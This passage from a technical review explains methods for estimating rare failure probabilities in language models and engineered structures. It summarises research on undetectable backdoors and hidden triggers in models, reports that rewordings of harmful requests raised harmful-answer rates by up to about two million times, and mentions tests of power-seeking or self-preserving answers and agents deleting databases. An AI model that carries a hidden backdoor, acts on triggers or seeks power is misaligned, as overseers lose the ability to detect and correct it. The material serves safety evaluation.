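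They tested TinyStories-8M on a single prompt, with 100-token answers. One of their scores was a readability index, which rises with the length of words and sentences. Children's stories should be easy to read, so a high value counts as a kind of failure. They compared the walk with 4.2 million plain samples, using the same number of generated tokens for both methods. The walk reached scores that plain sampling never produced, with probability densities orders of magnitude lower.

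The walk also showed that many of the least readable stories repeat one syllable dozens of times, a pattern that plain sampling would probably have missed. The model gives these stories a high probability, although no person would write them.

No independent reference exists for those extreme scores. Dorman and colleagues checked their estimates by doubling the length of the walks. Some tail values changed by nearly their full size, so the researchers conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but may change substantially with more steps.

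Yang and colleagues later ran the method on single-token events for which they had accurate reference values. They used ten-token answers from GPT-2 Small and gave the walk 38% more computing time than their own method used, including the time to train their method.

| Reference probability | Trained proposal | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
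| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |

The walk matched the trained proposal on the two most common events but never found the other three. Yang and colleagues attribute the misses to the walk's small changes. Rewriting the end of an answer may never lead to an isolated kind of failure, and the usual convergence checks can still pass.

The test may have been unnecessarily hard on the method. The researchers made one estimate per event and used the same ten bias strengths, from 0.1 to 1, for every event. Even for the most common event, only 0.10% of the walk's answers contained the target token, compared with 0.06% of ordinary answers, so the bias had little effect. Stronger biases might have reached the rarer tokens, though the walk might then have mixed badly. Dorman and colleagues published their paper seven months before this comparison,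 so it doesn't address these results, but they warn that their approach needs a smoothly varying substitute when the property of interest is almost always zero.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice of method depends first on what access the tester has to the model. The third column of the table below gives the rarest events for which each method's estimates have roughly matched a reference value.

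| Method | Access to the model | Rarest events checked | Largest model tested | Examples of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Weights | About 10⁻⁴ | Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | Needed |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | Weights | About 10⁻⁹ | Gemma-2, 2.6 billion | Not needed, but a search signal is |
| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | Activations for the best version, otherwise text only | About 10⁻⁵ | Llama-3.1-8B, 8 billion | Not needed, but a signal for partial answers is |
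| Random walk (Dorman and colleagues) | Text only | About 10⁻⁵ | GPT-2 Small, 120 million | Not needed, but a graded score is |

The rarity column isn't a fair way to rank the methods, because the studies tested different kinds of events. Yang and colleagues reached 10⁻⁹ on events whose probability they could calculate another way, while Angell and colleagues studied real harmful answers, where estimates can only be checked against plain sampling. For harmful answers from models of seven billion parameters or more, these studies couldn't reliably check estimates much below 10⁻⁴.

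Developers can use any of the four methods on their own models. An outside tester who gets only text can use the random walk or the score-only version of splitting, if the service lets them make the model continue a partial answer. The score-only version did worse than plain sampling on the toxic stories.

The steered proposal also requires examples of the failure, which a tester doesn't have when estimating how often a model does something it has never been seen to do. Yang and colleagues left the method out of their comparison for this reason.

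In testing larger models, developing a good signal and finding a trustworthy reference value will probably be harder than getting enough computing power. Dorman and colleagues generated about 10⁹ tokens for their histograms. According to figures they cite, Google was processing about 10¹⁵ tokens a month in 2025, or 10⁹ every few seconds.

### Long agent runs

An agent that works for hours may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and call many tools. None of these four papers tests such runs. Yang and colleagues stopped at 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues used single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

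Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling would extend to conversations and reasoning models. For a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's turns. The user's turns don't change the weight, because the same simulated user replies to either model. Tool outputs don't change it either, if the tools behave identically with both models. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include the reasoning tokens even if the judge reads only the final answer.

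The growth of the weights then becomes the main problem. Keeping 37% of the samples useful over 100,000 tokens would require the log-weight to vary by no more than about 0.003 per token, roughly a 0.3% change in each token's probability. Yang and colleagues' results are encouraging but cover only 10 to 50 tokens.

Changing the probabilities of only a few tokens would avoid most of the growth. Suppose an agent deletes a database only if it picks one particular command at one point in its run, which it does with probability 10⁻⁶. A proposal that raises this probability to 0.1 and leaves everything else unchanged gives every failing run the same weight, 10⁻⁵, however long the run is. But the tester would have to know in advance which decision matters. If the failure instead builds up through hundreds of small choices, the proposal has to change the probabilities of many tokens, and the weights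 spread out again.

Splitting and the random walk don't multiply ratios in this way, so they may suit long runs better. But both restart a run from the middle. For a written answer, the tester only has to copy the text so far, but for an agent, the tester also has to restore the files, databases and other systems to their state at that moment. This is possible in a sandbox that can save snapshots, but not when the agent has already sent an email or placed an order with a live service. Splitting would also need a signal, hours before the end, of which runs are likely to fail.

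## When no smooth measure leads to the failure

Splitting needs a signal that shows which unfinished runs are heading for failure. Every other method except plain Monte Carlo also needs more than a safe-or-failed result.

| Method | What it needs | Image classifier | Language model with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | Only the verdict | Available | Available |
| FORM | The gradient of g, and a boundary that stays flat out to where most failures lie | Gradient available, flatness doubtful | Text has no gradient |
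| SORM | The curvature of g at the design point | Zero in ReLU networks | None |
| Subset simulation | A ranking of safe samples that leads to the important failures | The margin gives a ranking, but not always a good one | Only if the tester can find a score |
| Importance sampling | A proposal that covers the whole failure region | Attacks or an exact search can help to build one | Examples of the failure or a search signal can help to build one |

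Rashki (2025), in *Asymptotic subset simulation*, writes that FORM and SORM work acceptably if the user knows things like the number of important failure regions. Subset simulation seems to need much less prior knowledge because it uses only the samples' ranking by g, but that ranking can be misleading.

### A ranking that leads the wrong way

Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, objects that the method extrapolates. It assumes that the samples closest to failure at an early level are on the way to the most likely failures. His simplest counterexample has two standard normal inputs, and the system fails if u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5. The u₁ region has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ and the u₂ region only 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the first accounts for 99% of the total. The limit state function is the smaller of two numbers:

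g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond it;

g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1u₂ beyond it.

As its input rises, g₁ falls slowly at first and steeply just before failure, while g₂ falls steeply at first and slowly just before failure. The next table, calculated from the normal distribution, shows where the levels lie if the method keeps 10% of its samples each time.

| Level | Probability | Inputs inside the level | Share on the u₁ side |
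|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | u₁ > 1.65 or u₂ > 1.62 | 49% |
| 2 | 10⁻² | u₁ > 3.73 or u₂ > 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | u₁ > 3.81 or u₂ > 3.11 | 7% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | u₁ > 3.89 or u₂ > 3.89 | 50% |
| Failure | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | u₁ > 4 or u₂ > 5 | 99% |

At level 2, the method keeps 100 of its 1,000 samples. On average only one of these is on the u₁ side, and often none is. The random walks are then unlikely to find that side again, because the two parts of the level meet only where both inputs are large. Only about one in 10,000 samples with u₂ > 2.33 also has u₁ > 3.73. The run continues along the u₂ side and returns a failure probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low. Breitung stresses that the user can't tell from the output that the estimate is wrong.

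His separate essay, *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, explains the problem in terms of design points, the most likely point at each level. The design point can jump to a different place from one level to the next, but new samples are drawn only near existing ones. In the example, the design point is on the u₂ axis at levels 2 and 3, but at u₁ = 4 for the real failure region.

The choice of g causes the problem. If g is instead the smaller of 4 − u₁ and 5 − u₂, the system fails on the same inputs, but the u₁ side has more than 90% of the probability at every level, so subset simulation works well. FORM works with either function. With Breitung's g, the standard search goes from the origin to u₁ = 8.5 and then straight to the design point at u₁ = 4, which gives a failure probability within 1% of the true value. Breitung illustrates subset simulation's dependence on g with another pair of functions,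 for which he reports an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. With the formula as printed, however, the samples should reach the right region, because the ranking near the origin already favours it.

A classifier's margin has the same structure as Breitung's g. It is the smallest of several gaps, one for each wrong class, and in a ReLU network each gap is piecewise linear. One gap could shrink quickly at first and then level off, drawing samples away from a more likely error. Webb and colleagues saw no sign of this where errors were common enough to check with plain Monte Carlo, but they had no such check for their smallest estimates. Running the method separately for each wrong class and adding up the results would stop one class from drawing samples away from another, but it would take nine runs for a ten-class network and 999 for ImageNet.

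### Replies and repairs

Supporters of subset simulation have mostly responded by looking for diagnostics and repairs. Au and Wang's 2014 book on the method already included a case where the samples have difficulty reaching the failure region, and advised users to look for a kink in the curve of estimated probability against g. Breitung replies that his examples require an understanding of the geometry that such curves generally can't provide. Au, who co-invented the method, also co-wrote *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (2017), which examines the dependence on g and proposes an improvement. *Subset sampling method*, from the manual for the reliability software OpenTURNS, accepts the counterexamples and recommends using any physical knowledge of the system to avoid dramatic errors.

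Repeating the whole run several times may not correct the estimate, because most runs can be far too low even when the average over many runs is accurate. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated Breitung's piecewise linear example 10,000 times at each of several sample sizes, keeping 20% of the samples per level. With 500 samples per level, the average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, about 1% above the reference value, but most runs were far too low and the typical error was a factor of about 80. In a few runs, samples on the u₁ side happened to survive and multiply, and the resulting overestimates raised the average.

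Averaging therefore works, but it takes more evaluations of g than plain Monte Carlo. The standard deviation of a single run was 2.9 times the average, so a relative error of 10% requires about 840 runs, or 3.8 million evaluations, compared with 3.1 million for plain Monte Carlo. A tester who makes only five runs may well get similar estimates that are all wrong.

Losing a failure region doesn't always bias the estimate. Breitung also tested g = 15 − |u₁u₂|, which has four equally likely failure regions, and found all four in only nine of 50 runs. He concluded that combining runs would still underestimate the failure probability. But Kanjilal and Bect ran nearly the same function, with 12 in place of 15, and their average estimates were 4% to 14% too high. When one region loses all its samples by chance, samples in the other regions replace them, and because the regions are identical, the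 later factors do not change. A tester who wants to know the ways a system can fail would still miss some.

Kanjilal and Bect's fix is to divide the input space into cones extending from the origin and give each cone its own series of levels, so that a region where g falls quickly can no longer draw samples away from a region in another cone. With one failure region in each of two cones and 4,000 samples per level, a relative error of 10% would take about 600,000 evaluations, a fifth of what plain Monte Carlo needs. When they instead drew the boundary through the smaller region, leaving half of it in the same cone as the main region, the method did no better than ordinary subset simulation. The tester therefore needs some idea of where the failures are. Without one, a natural choice is to divide the space by the sign of each input, but 784 pixels would then give about 10²³⁶ cones.

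*Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) proposes another fix for runs whose samples fail to explore the whole space. Breitung prefers to search for the lowest g on a series of spheres around the origin, starting afresh on each one. In his example, a thorough search of the sphere of radius 4 would find the point that the samples missed. But each search is a difficult optimisation problem, and he concedes that the approach is slower.

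### Failures that either happen or do not

In Breitung's examples, g at least falls gradually on the way to failure. A database deletion, by contrast, either happens or doesn't. If g is 1 for a safe run and 0 for a deletion, subset simulation can't rank the safe runs by how close they came to failure, because they all have the same g. FORM has no direction to follow either, because the slope of g is zero everywhere except at the jump.

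In theory, the perfect progress score is the probability that a run will end in failure, given everything that has happened so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* points out that calculating this score is as hard as the original problem, because its value at the start of the run is the failure probability. An exact calculation has to add up all possible continuations, and GPT-2 Small can write about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers. Training a model to predict the score is no easier, because it requires examples of failure, which ordinary runs almost never produce.

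The tester must therefore use a substitute, such as whether the agent has obtained administrator rights or started writing a delete command. Suppose 70% of deletions come from an explicit delete command and 30% from a cleanup script that the agent runs for some other reason. A score based on delete commands steers the samples toward the first group. If the samples happen to include no cleanup failures, the estimate will be 30% too low. If the proportions are reversed, it will be 70% too low. As in the two-region example, the samples would not reveal the error.

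The estimator of Liu and colleagues is unbiased whatever signal guides it, but a single run can still be far from the true value. In their toxic-story test, 91% of runs with randomly grouped answers returned an estimate of zero, compared with 3% to 9% of runs with an informative signal. For the random-group runs to average out to the true value, the remaining 9% must average about 11 times that value.

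How a method uses its score also matters. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* compares two ways of training a proposal with the same score, for a token with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. A cross-entropy method raised the token's frequency only to about 1 in 1,000, while training on the score's gradient produced it in 62% of answers. The cross-entropy method works by selection, so it can only reinforce what is already in the batch, while the gradient can also be used to make an unseen token more likely. A tester whose score gives only a ranking can't use the gradient method.

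### Hidden triggers

Some failures have no useful substitute score. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its prompt is one exact sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. If every token is equally likely at each position, the probability of drawing this prompt is 50,000⁻¹⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁷. A computer that had tried a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁶ prompts.

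If the model reacts only to the complete sequence, a prompt with nine correct tokens gets the same response as one with none, so no ranking based on the output can lead to the trigger. This is a bigger obstacle than the small probability, because a tester could find the sequence one position at a time, in at most 500,000 attempts, if the output changed slightly with each correct token. The estimate of nearly zero would be correct for random prompts, but it would not measure the risk from someone who knows the sequence.

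Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can also be impossible for a tester with access to the weights to find signs of the trigger there. They consider a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer and adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets the company change the classifier's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

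Their first construction adds to any classifier a check for a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only run the classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which the original and modified classifiers differ. No practical search that relies on the outputs, including subset simulation, can therefore succeed, because the margin is the same in both classifiers until someone supplies a valid signature. Someone who inspects the network might still notice the added check.

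The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simpler models, which compute a layer of random features and train only what comes after it. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. No practical estimation method could reliably give the backdoored model a higher failure probability than a clean one, because the difference would reveal the backdoor.

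Later work extended the result towards language models. *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer with built-in cryptographic functions that prevent a defender from triggering the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers more general neural networks, if the developer first scrambles them with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation.

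Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a function close to linear. The user can then work out the answer to one input from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen inputs, which are very unlikely to contain the trigger.

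The theorems rule out a method that finds every failure in every network. But all of these backdoors were built deliberately, so the theorems do not show that ordinary training produces failures that are equally well hidden.

### When the judge is wrong

So far, the judge's verdict has counted as the truth. For rare failures, even a small error rate in the judge can matter more than the sampling error. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of real failures that the judge flags, and f the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags answers at a rate of

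ps + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the true failure rate is p = 10⁻⁵, and a judge catches every real failure but also flags a fraction f = 1 in 1,000 of safe answers. A million answers contain about 10 failures, and the judge flags these along with about 1,000 safe answers. About 99% of the flags are false, and the estimated failure rate is 1.01 × 10⁻³, which is 101 times too high. A faster sampling method would only estimate this wrong rate more precisely. Even an ideal proposal distribution that generated only flagged answers would yield about 100 false flags for every real failure.

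Angell and colleagues' results allow a rough check on their judge. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, each request would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests. If false flags are equally likely for every request, their rate for that model can't be much higher than 1 in 50,000. That rate would still be twice a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

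Missed failures bias the estimate downwards. A judge that never flags a safe answer but misses 30% of failures gives an estimate 30% too low. The bias is greater if the judge misses a whole type of failure, because a search guided by its scores will also avoid that type. False alarms and missed failures can partly cancel, so a plausible estimate is not evidence that the judge is accurate.

Human labels can correct the estimate, but the choice of answers to label matters. The simplest correction is to label a random sample of answers by hand, subtract the judge's verdict from each human label (both are 1 for a failure and 0 for safe), and add the average difference to the judge's rate. If the human labels are right, this removes both kinds of bias. But with f = 1 in 1,000, the differences have a variance of about 10⁻³, so measuring their average to within 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true failure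 rate, takes about a billion labels. Estimating the failure rate from the human labels alone would take only ten million for the same precision.

Labelling only flagged answers takes far less work. About 1% of them are real failures, so a random sample of roughly 10,000 flagged answers contains about 100 failures and measures that share with a relative error of about 10%. Multiplying the share by the rate at which the judge flags answers removes the false flags from the estimate. With plain sampling, the tester must still generate about ten million answers to get that many flags, but people read only one in a thousand of them. Importance sampling can reduce how many answers the tester must generate, as long as each label is weighted by its answer's importance weight.

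Missed failures are much harder to correct for because they are hidden among the answers the judge passed. If the judge misses 30% of failures, only three in a million of those answers are bad. Even if people labeled a million of them and found no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of missed failures would be 3 × 10⁻⁶, still 30% of the true failure rate.

A graded judge can make this search more efficient. With the five-step scores that Angell and colleagues use, people could label most of the answers that score 0.5, one step below the threshold, and a small random share of those that score lower. Weighting each label by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimate unbiased. This saves a lot of labelling if most missed failures score just below the threshold, but it does little for failures that the judge confidently scores as 0. Testing the judge on known failures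 gives another estimate of s, but it applies only if those failures resemble the undiscovered ones.

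## When the distribution of inputs is not known

A failure probability holds only for the input distribution that the tester assumed, even if the judge is perfect and the calculation is exact. Rare failures often come from extreme inputs, which have few measurements, so the result depends most on the part of the distribution that the tester knows least about.

Suppose a system fails when one input is more than six standard deviations above its mean. If the input is normally distributed, the failure probability is about 10⁻⁹. If it follows a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance, the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

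| Standard deviations above the mean | Probability beyond, normal | Probability beyond, Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 2.5 × 10⁻² | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 56 |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,300 |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 290,000 |

In either case, a hundred measurements would contain two or three values above two standard deviations and probably none above three. Even under the t distribution, we would expect only one value above six in about 3,500 measurements.

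FORM, importance sampling and subset simulation all assume the input distribution is correct, so they can't reveal this kind of error. The 781 mm timber beam from the first section is a less extreme example. Its failure probability was about 4 in 10,000 with a normally distributed load. It rises to about 17 in 10,000 if the load instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a common model for the largest load over a period, with the same mean and standard deviation.

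### What engineers take the numbers to mean

Structural engineers have known about this problem for decades. Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, wrote that the choice of distribution is arbitrary, and that this is most harmful when a design has to be very reliable and data are scarce. JCSS's *Annex D* separates uncertainty about a distribution's parameters, such as its mean, from uncertainty about its type. Results may be very sensitive to the type, but reducing uncertainty about it takes unrealistic amounts of data. JCSS therefore standardises the distribution types in its model code, so engineers who follow the code make the same assumptions about the tail, though these may be wrong.

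Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005) note in *Structural Reliability Methods* that two models that fit the same data should ideally give the same failure probability, but that this gets harder to achieve as failures get rarer. They therefore recommend that engineers compare designs only within one model and that codes prescribe the tails of the input distributions. The resulting "formal probabilities" can rank designs but have limited power to predict failures. A code committee sets the acceptable limit by choosing an existing design that the profession considers just safe enough and calculating its failure probability with the same model.

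In the table above, moving the failure threshold from five to six standard deviations reduces the probability of failure under both distributions, by a factor of 290 under the normal but only 2.3 under the t. The ranking of two designs can change if they depend on different inputs. Suppose one design fails at six standard deviations of a wind load and another fails at five standard deviations of a material strength. If both inputs are normal, the first design is safer. If only the wind load follows the t distribution, the first design is about 1,000 times more likely to fail than the second.

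Engineers disagree about whether these probabilities are meaningful beyond such comparisons. JCSS considers three interpretations of a failure probability. The first is the share of similar structures that will fail, which JCSS rules out for structural design because the data are too scarce. The second is a formal quantity that is useful only because engineers have calibrated it to successful past practice. JCSS prefers the third, a degree of belief that should be right on average over many decisions, provided the experts' judgement is neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. It also warns that the calculations leave out gross errors, such as design mistakes, which are one of the main reasons calculated probabilities differ from actual failure rates.

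Ditlevsen and Madsen think even formal probabilities should be tested. If a failure with a tiny calculated probability happens and no gross error explains it, they say engineers should re-examine the model. Because such failures are so rare, they think perhaps the only way to test the ranking itself is for codes to lower the required reliability gradually until enough structures fail. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that people still discuss what these probabilities mean after more than 50 years of use.

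### Bounds and sets of distributions

Some engineers include their uncertainty about the distribution in the calculation. Beck and Zuev treat unknown parameters as additional random inputs, and some researchers call the result a robust failure probability. Suppose an engineer has 30 measurements of a normally distributed input, and the system fails at six sample standard deviations above the sample mean. If the engineer treats the sample mean and standard deviation as exact, the failure probability is 10⁻⁹. Averaging over the means and standard deviations that the data allow, with the usual uninformative prior, gives about 10⁻⁶. This thousandfold increase reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, because the calculation still assumes that the distribution is normal.

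Another approach is to calculate a range for the failure probability. A probability box, or p-box, replaces a single cumulative distribution function with a lower and an upper limit. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) describes two types, including the parametric p-box, which fixes the family of distributions and lets its parameters vary within intervals. In the six-standard-deviation example, if the input is normal but its standard deviation could be up to 10% higher or lower, the failure probability lies between 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

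A free p-box allows any distribution between the two limits. If the engineer knows only the mean and variance, Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of exceeding the mean by k standard deviations to 1/(1 + k²), which is 2.7% for k = 6. The lower limit is zero. More information narrows the range, as *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) describes. For example, knowing that the density has a single peak reduces the upper limit to 1.2%, which is still far too high to show that a building meets a target failure probability of 10⁻⁶.

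Computing time is less of an obstacle. The 2017 paper replaces the mechanical model with a fast statistical approximation and needs about as many runs of the full model as an ordinary analysis does. The range is wide because the data are scarce, so a better algorithm can't narrow it.

In one example, Ben-Haim and Cogan consider a part that fails if its stiffness exceeds a threshold outside the range in which the probability density of the stiffness is known. They calculate how wrong the estimated density could be before the failure probability exceeds an acceptable limit. Elishakoff and Santoro describe failure probabilities as extremely sensitive to errors in models, numerical methods and data, and discuss methods that do not use probabilities, such as intervals and fuzzy sets. Ditlevsen and Madsen acknowledge fuzzy sets but consider probability the better tool for decisions. JCSS likewise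 does not consider it realistic to return to deterministic rules whenever data are scarce.

### Noise and prompts

Most of the classifier tests in earlier sections changed each pixel independently, by a normal or uniform random amount. This noise was a modelling choice and was not based on measurements of how real images vary. In the earlier 784-pixel example, the nearest error was 0.5 away, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel gave a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ if the boundary was flat.

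Suppose a change in lighting instead shifts every pixel by the same random amount, also with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical shift has a length of 2.8, all in one direction. If the shift's component towards the boundary is a tenth of that length, the failure probability is Φ(−0.5/0.28), or 3.7%. If that component is zero, changes in lighting never cause this error. Each pixel on its own varies in the same way in all three cases.

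Prompts are harder still, because researchers have no agreed distribution for them. A company's records show how people used its previous model, but people use a model with new abilities in new ways. Angell and colleagues tested fixed sets of questions and list a realistic model of ordinary users' prompts as valuable future work. Their results also show that the exact wording of a question can matter a lot.

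### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get around the tested models' safety training. They then used their importance sampling method to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each version. The table shows the results for one request, which asks how to spread xenophobic attitudes.

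| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

For Llama, the highest probability is about two million times the original. Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours overestimates, and the smallest values are too low to check. But plain sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers per prompt, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of 100 original requests and to 61% of their most harmful rewordings. For Phi-4, the share rose from 5% to 31%.

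Some rewordings changed the meaning of the request. For example, one original request described a credit card dispute as a way to trick a shop, and the reworded version left out the trick. Angell and colleagues still judge that the rewordings generally kept the meaning.

The overall failure rate therefore depends on how often people use each wording, which nobody has measured. If the 26 versions of the xenophobia request were equally common, Llama's average failure probability would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the figure for the original wording. If one person in a million used the worst version, that version would add only 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to the average.

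Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from new prompts. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most τ. If n new prompts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of prompts are above τ, 100 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests, and the resulting forecasts for the other 70% were reliable.

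This was a fairly easy test. The researchers appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most "unseen" prompts would have been new versions of requests already in the first group. The second group was also only a little over twice as large as the first. Because the forecast uses the observed shares directly, it is zero for any τ that no tested prompt exceeded, however large n is.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

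Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the worst query they tested. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest of many random values. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share S of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln S = aψ + b.
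4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in real use. The score there is −(ln n + b)/a. Converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line has some basis in theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel, ln S is close to a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how a language model's prediction error falls with more training.

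Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have failure probabilities p of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, it would be 4.1 for 100,000 queries, which gives a worst failure probability of 1.7%. If the top 0.1% threshold were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be only 0.27%. The real method fits ten points instead of two, but Jones and colleagues still list its sensitivity to the particular test set as a weakness.

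They tested it on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. In most tests, p was the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, because they could calculate this in a single run. They compared the method with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

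| Forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure in all n queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline underestimated the worst query in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. It does badly for the same reason as the normal distribution in the six-standard-deviation example. It fits the many ordinary queries well, but those queries provide little information about the few extreme ones.

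An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets improved the forecasts, and when Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

Two other tests came closer to real use. In the first, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword anywhere in each answer. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5, but this test could hardly detect failure probabilities much below 1 in 500. In the second, they varied the instructions that set up a model as an assistant and measured how often it chose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice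 questions. The average error was 0.06, though they caution that such answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended tasks.

The extrapolation assumes that the ten highest scores lie on the straight part of the tail and that nothing different lies further out. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of an unusual kind that causes failure half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of including one, so the fitted line would almost certainly not reflect such queries. The chance that at least one appears among 100,000 real queries is 63%. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, but a deployment of a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000.

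Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when they differ. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, but note that users may find new applications and that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### A limit on the effect of changing use

A simple argument limits how much a change in the distribution can matter. Let f(x) be the probability of input x in the test, r(x) its probability in real use, and h(x) the probability that the system fails on it. Suppose that real use makes no input more than M times likelier than the test does, so r(x) ≤ M f(x) for every x. Then

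p_real = Σ h(x) r(x) ≤ M × Σ h(x) f(x) = M × p_test.

If the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ under the test distribution and no input is more than M = 100 times likelier in real use, the failure probability in real use is at most 10⁻⁶, wherever the failures are. This limit can't be improved without knowing where they are, because they might all be on inputs that became exactly M times likelier.

But M has to hold for every input. In the example that opened this section, the t density is about 37,000 times the normal density at six standard deviations, and the ratio grows without limit further out, so no such M exists. Long prompts can also require a very large M, because the ratio r(x)/f(x) is an importance weight and multiplies from token to token. If each token can be 1% more likely in real use, a prompt of 1,000 tokens can be about 21,000 times more likely.

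The limit is more useful for broad categories of use. Suppose a tester sorts prompts into 20 categories, such as coding and medical questions, and real use differs from the test only in how often each category appears. M is then the largest ratio of a category's share of real use to its share of the test. If each category makes up 5% of the test, M cannot exceed 20, because no category can make up more than 100% of real use.

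This protection requires a stricter test. To guarantee a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ with M = 20, the tester has to show that the probability is below 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the test. With plain Monte Carlo, that takes 60 million trials without a failure.

New kinds of input weaken the guarantee further. If a share ε of real inputs falls outside the region where the factor M holds, the limit becomes

p_real ≤ M × p_test + ε.

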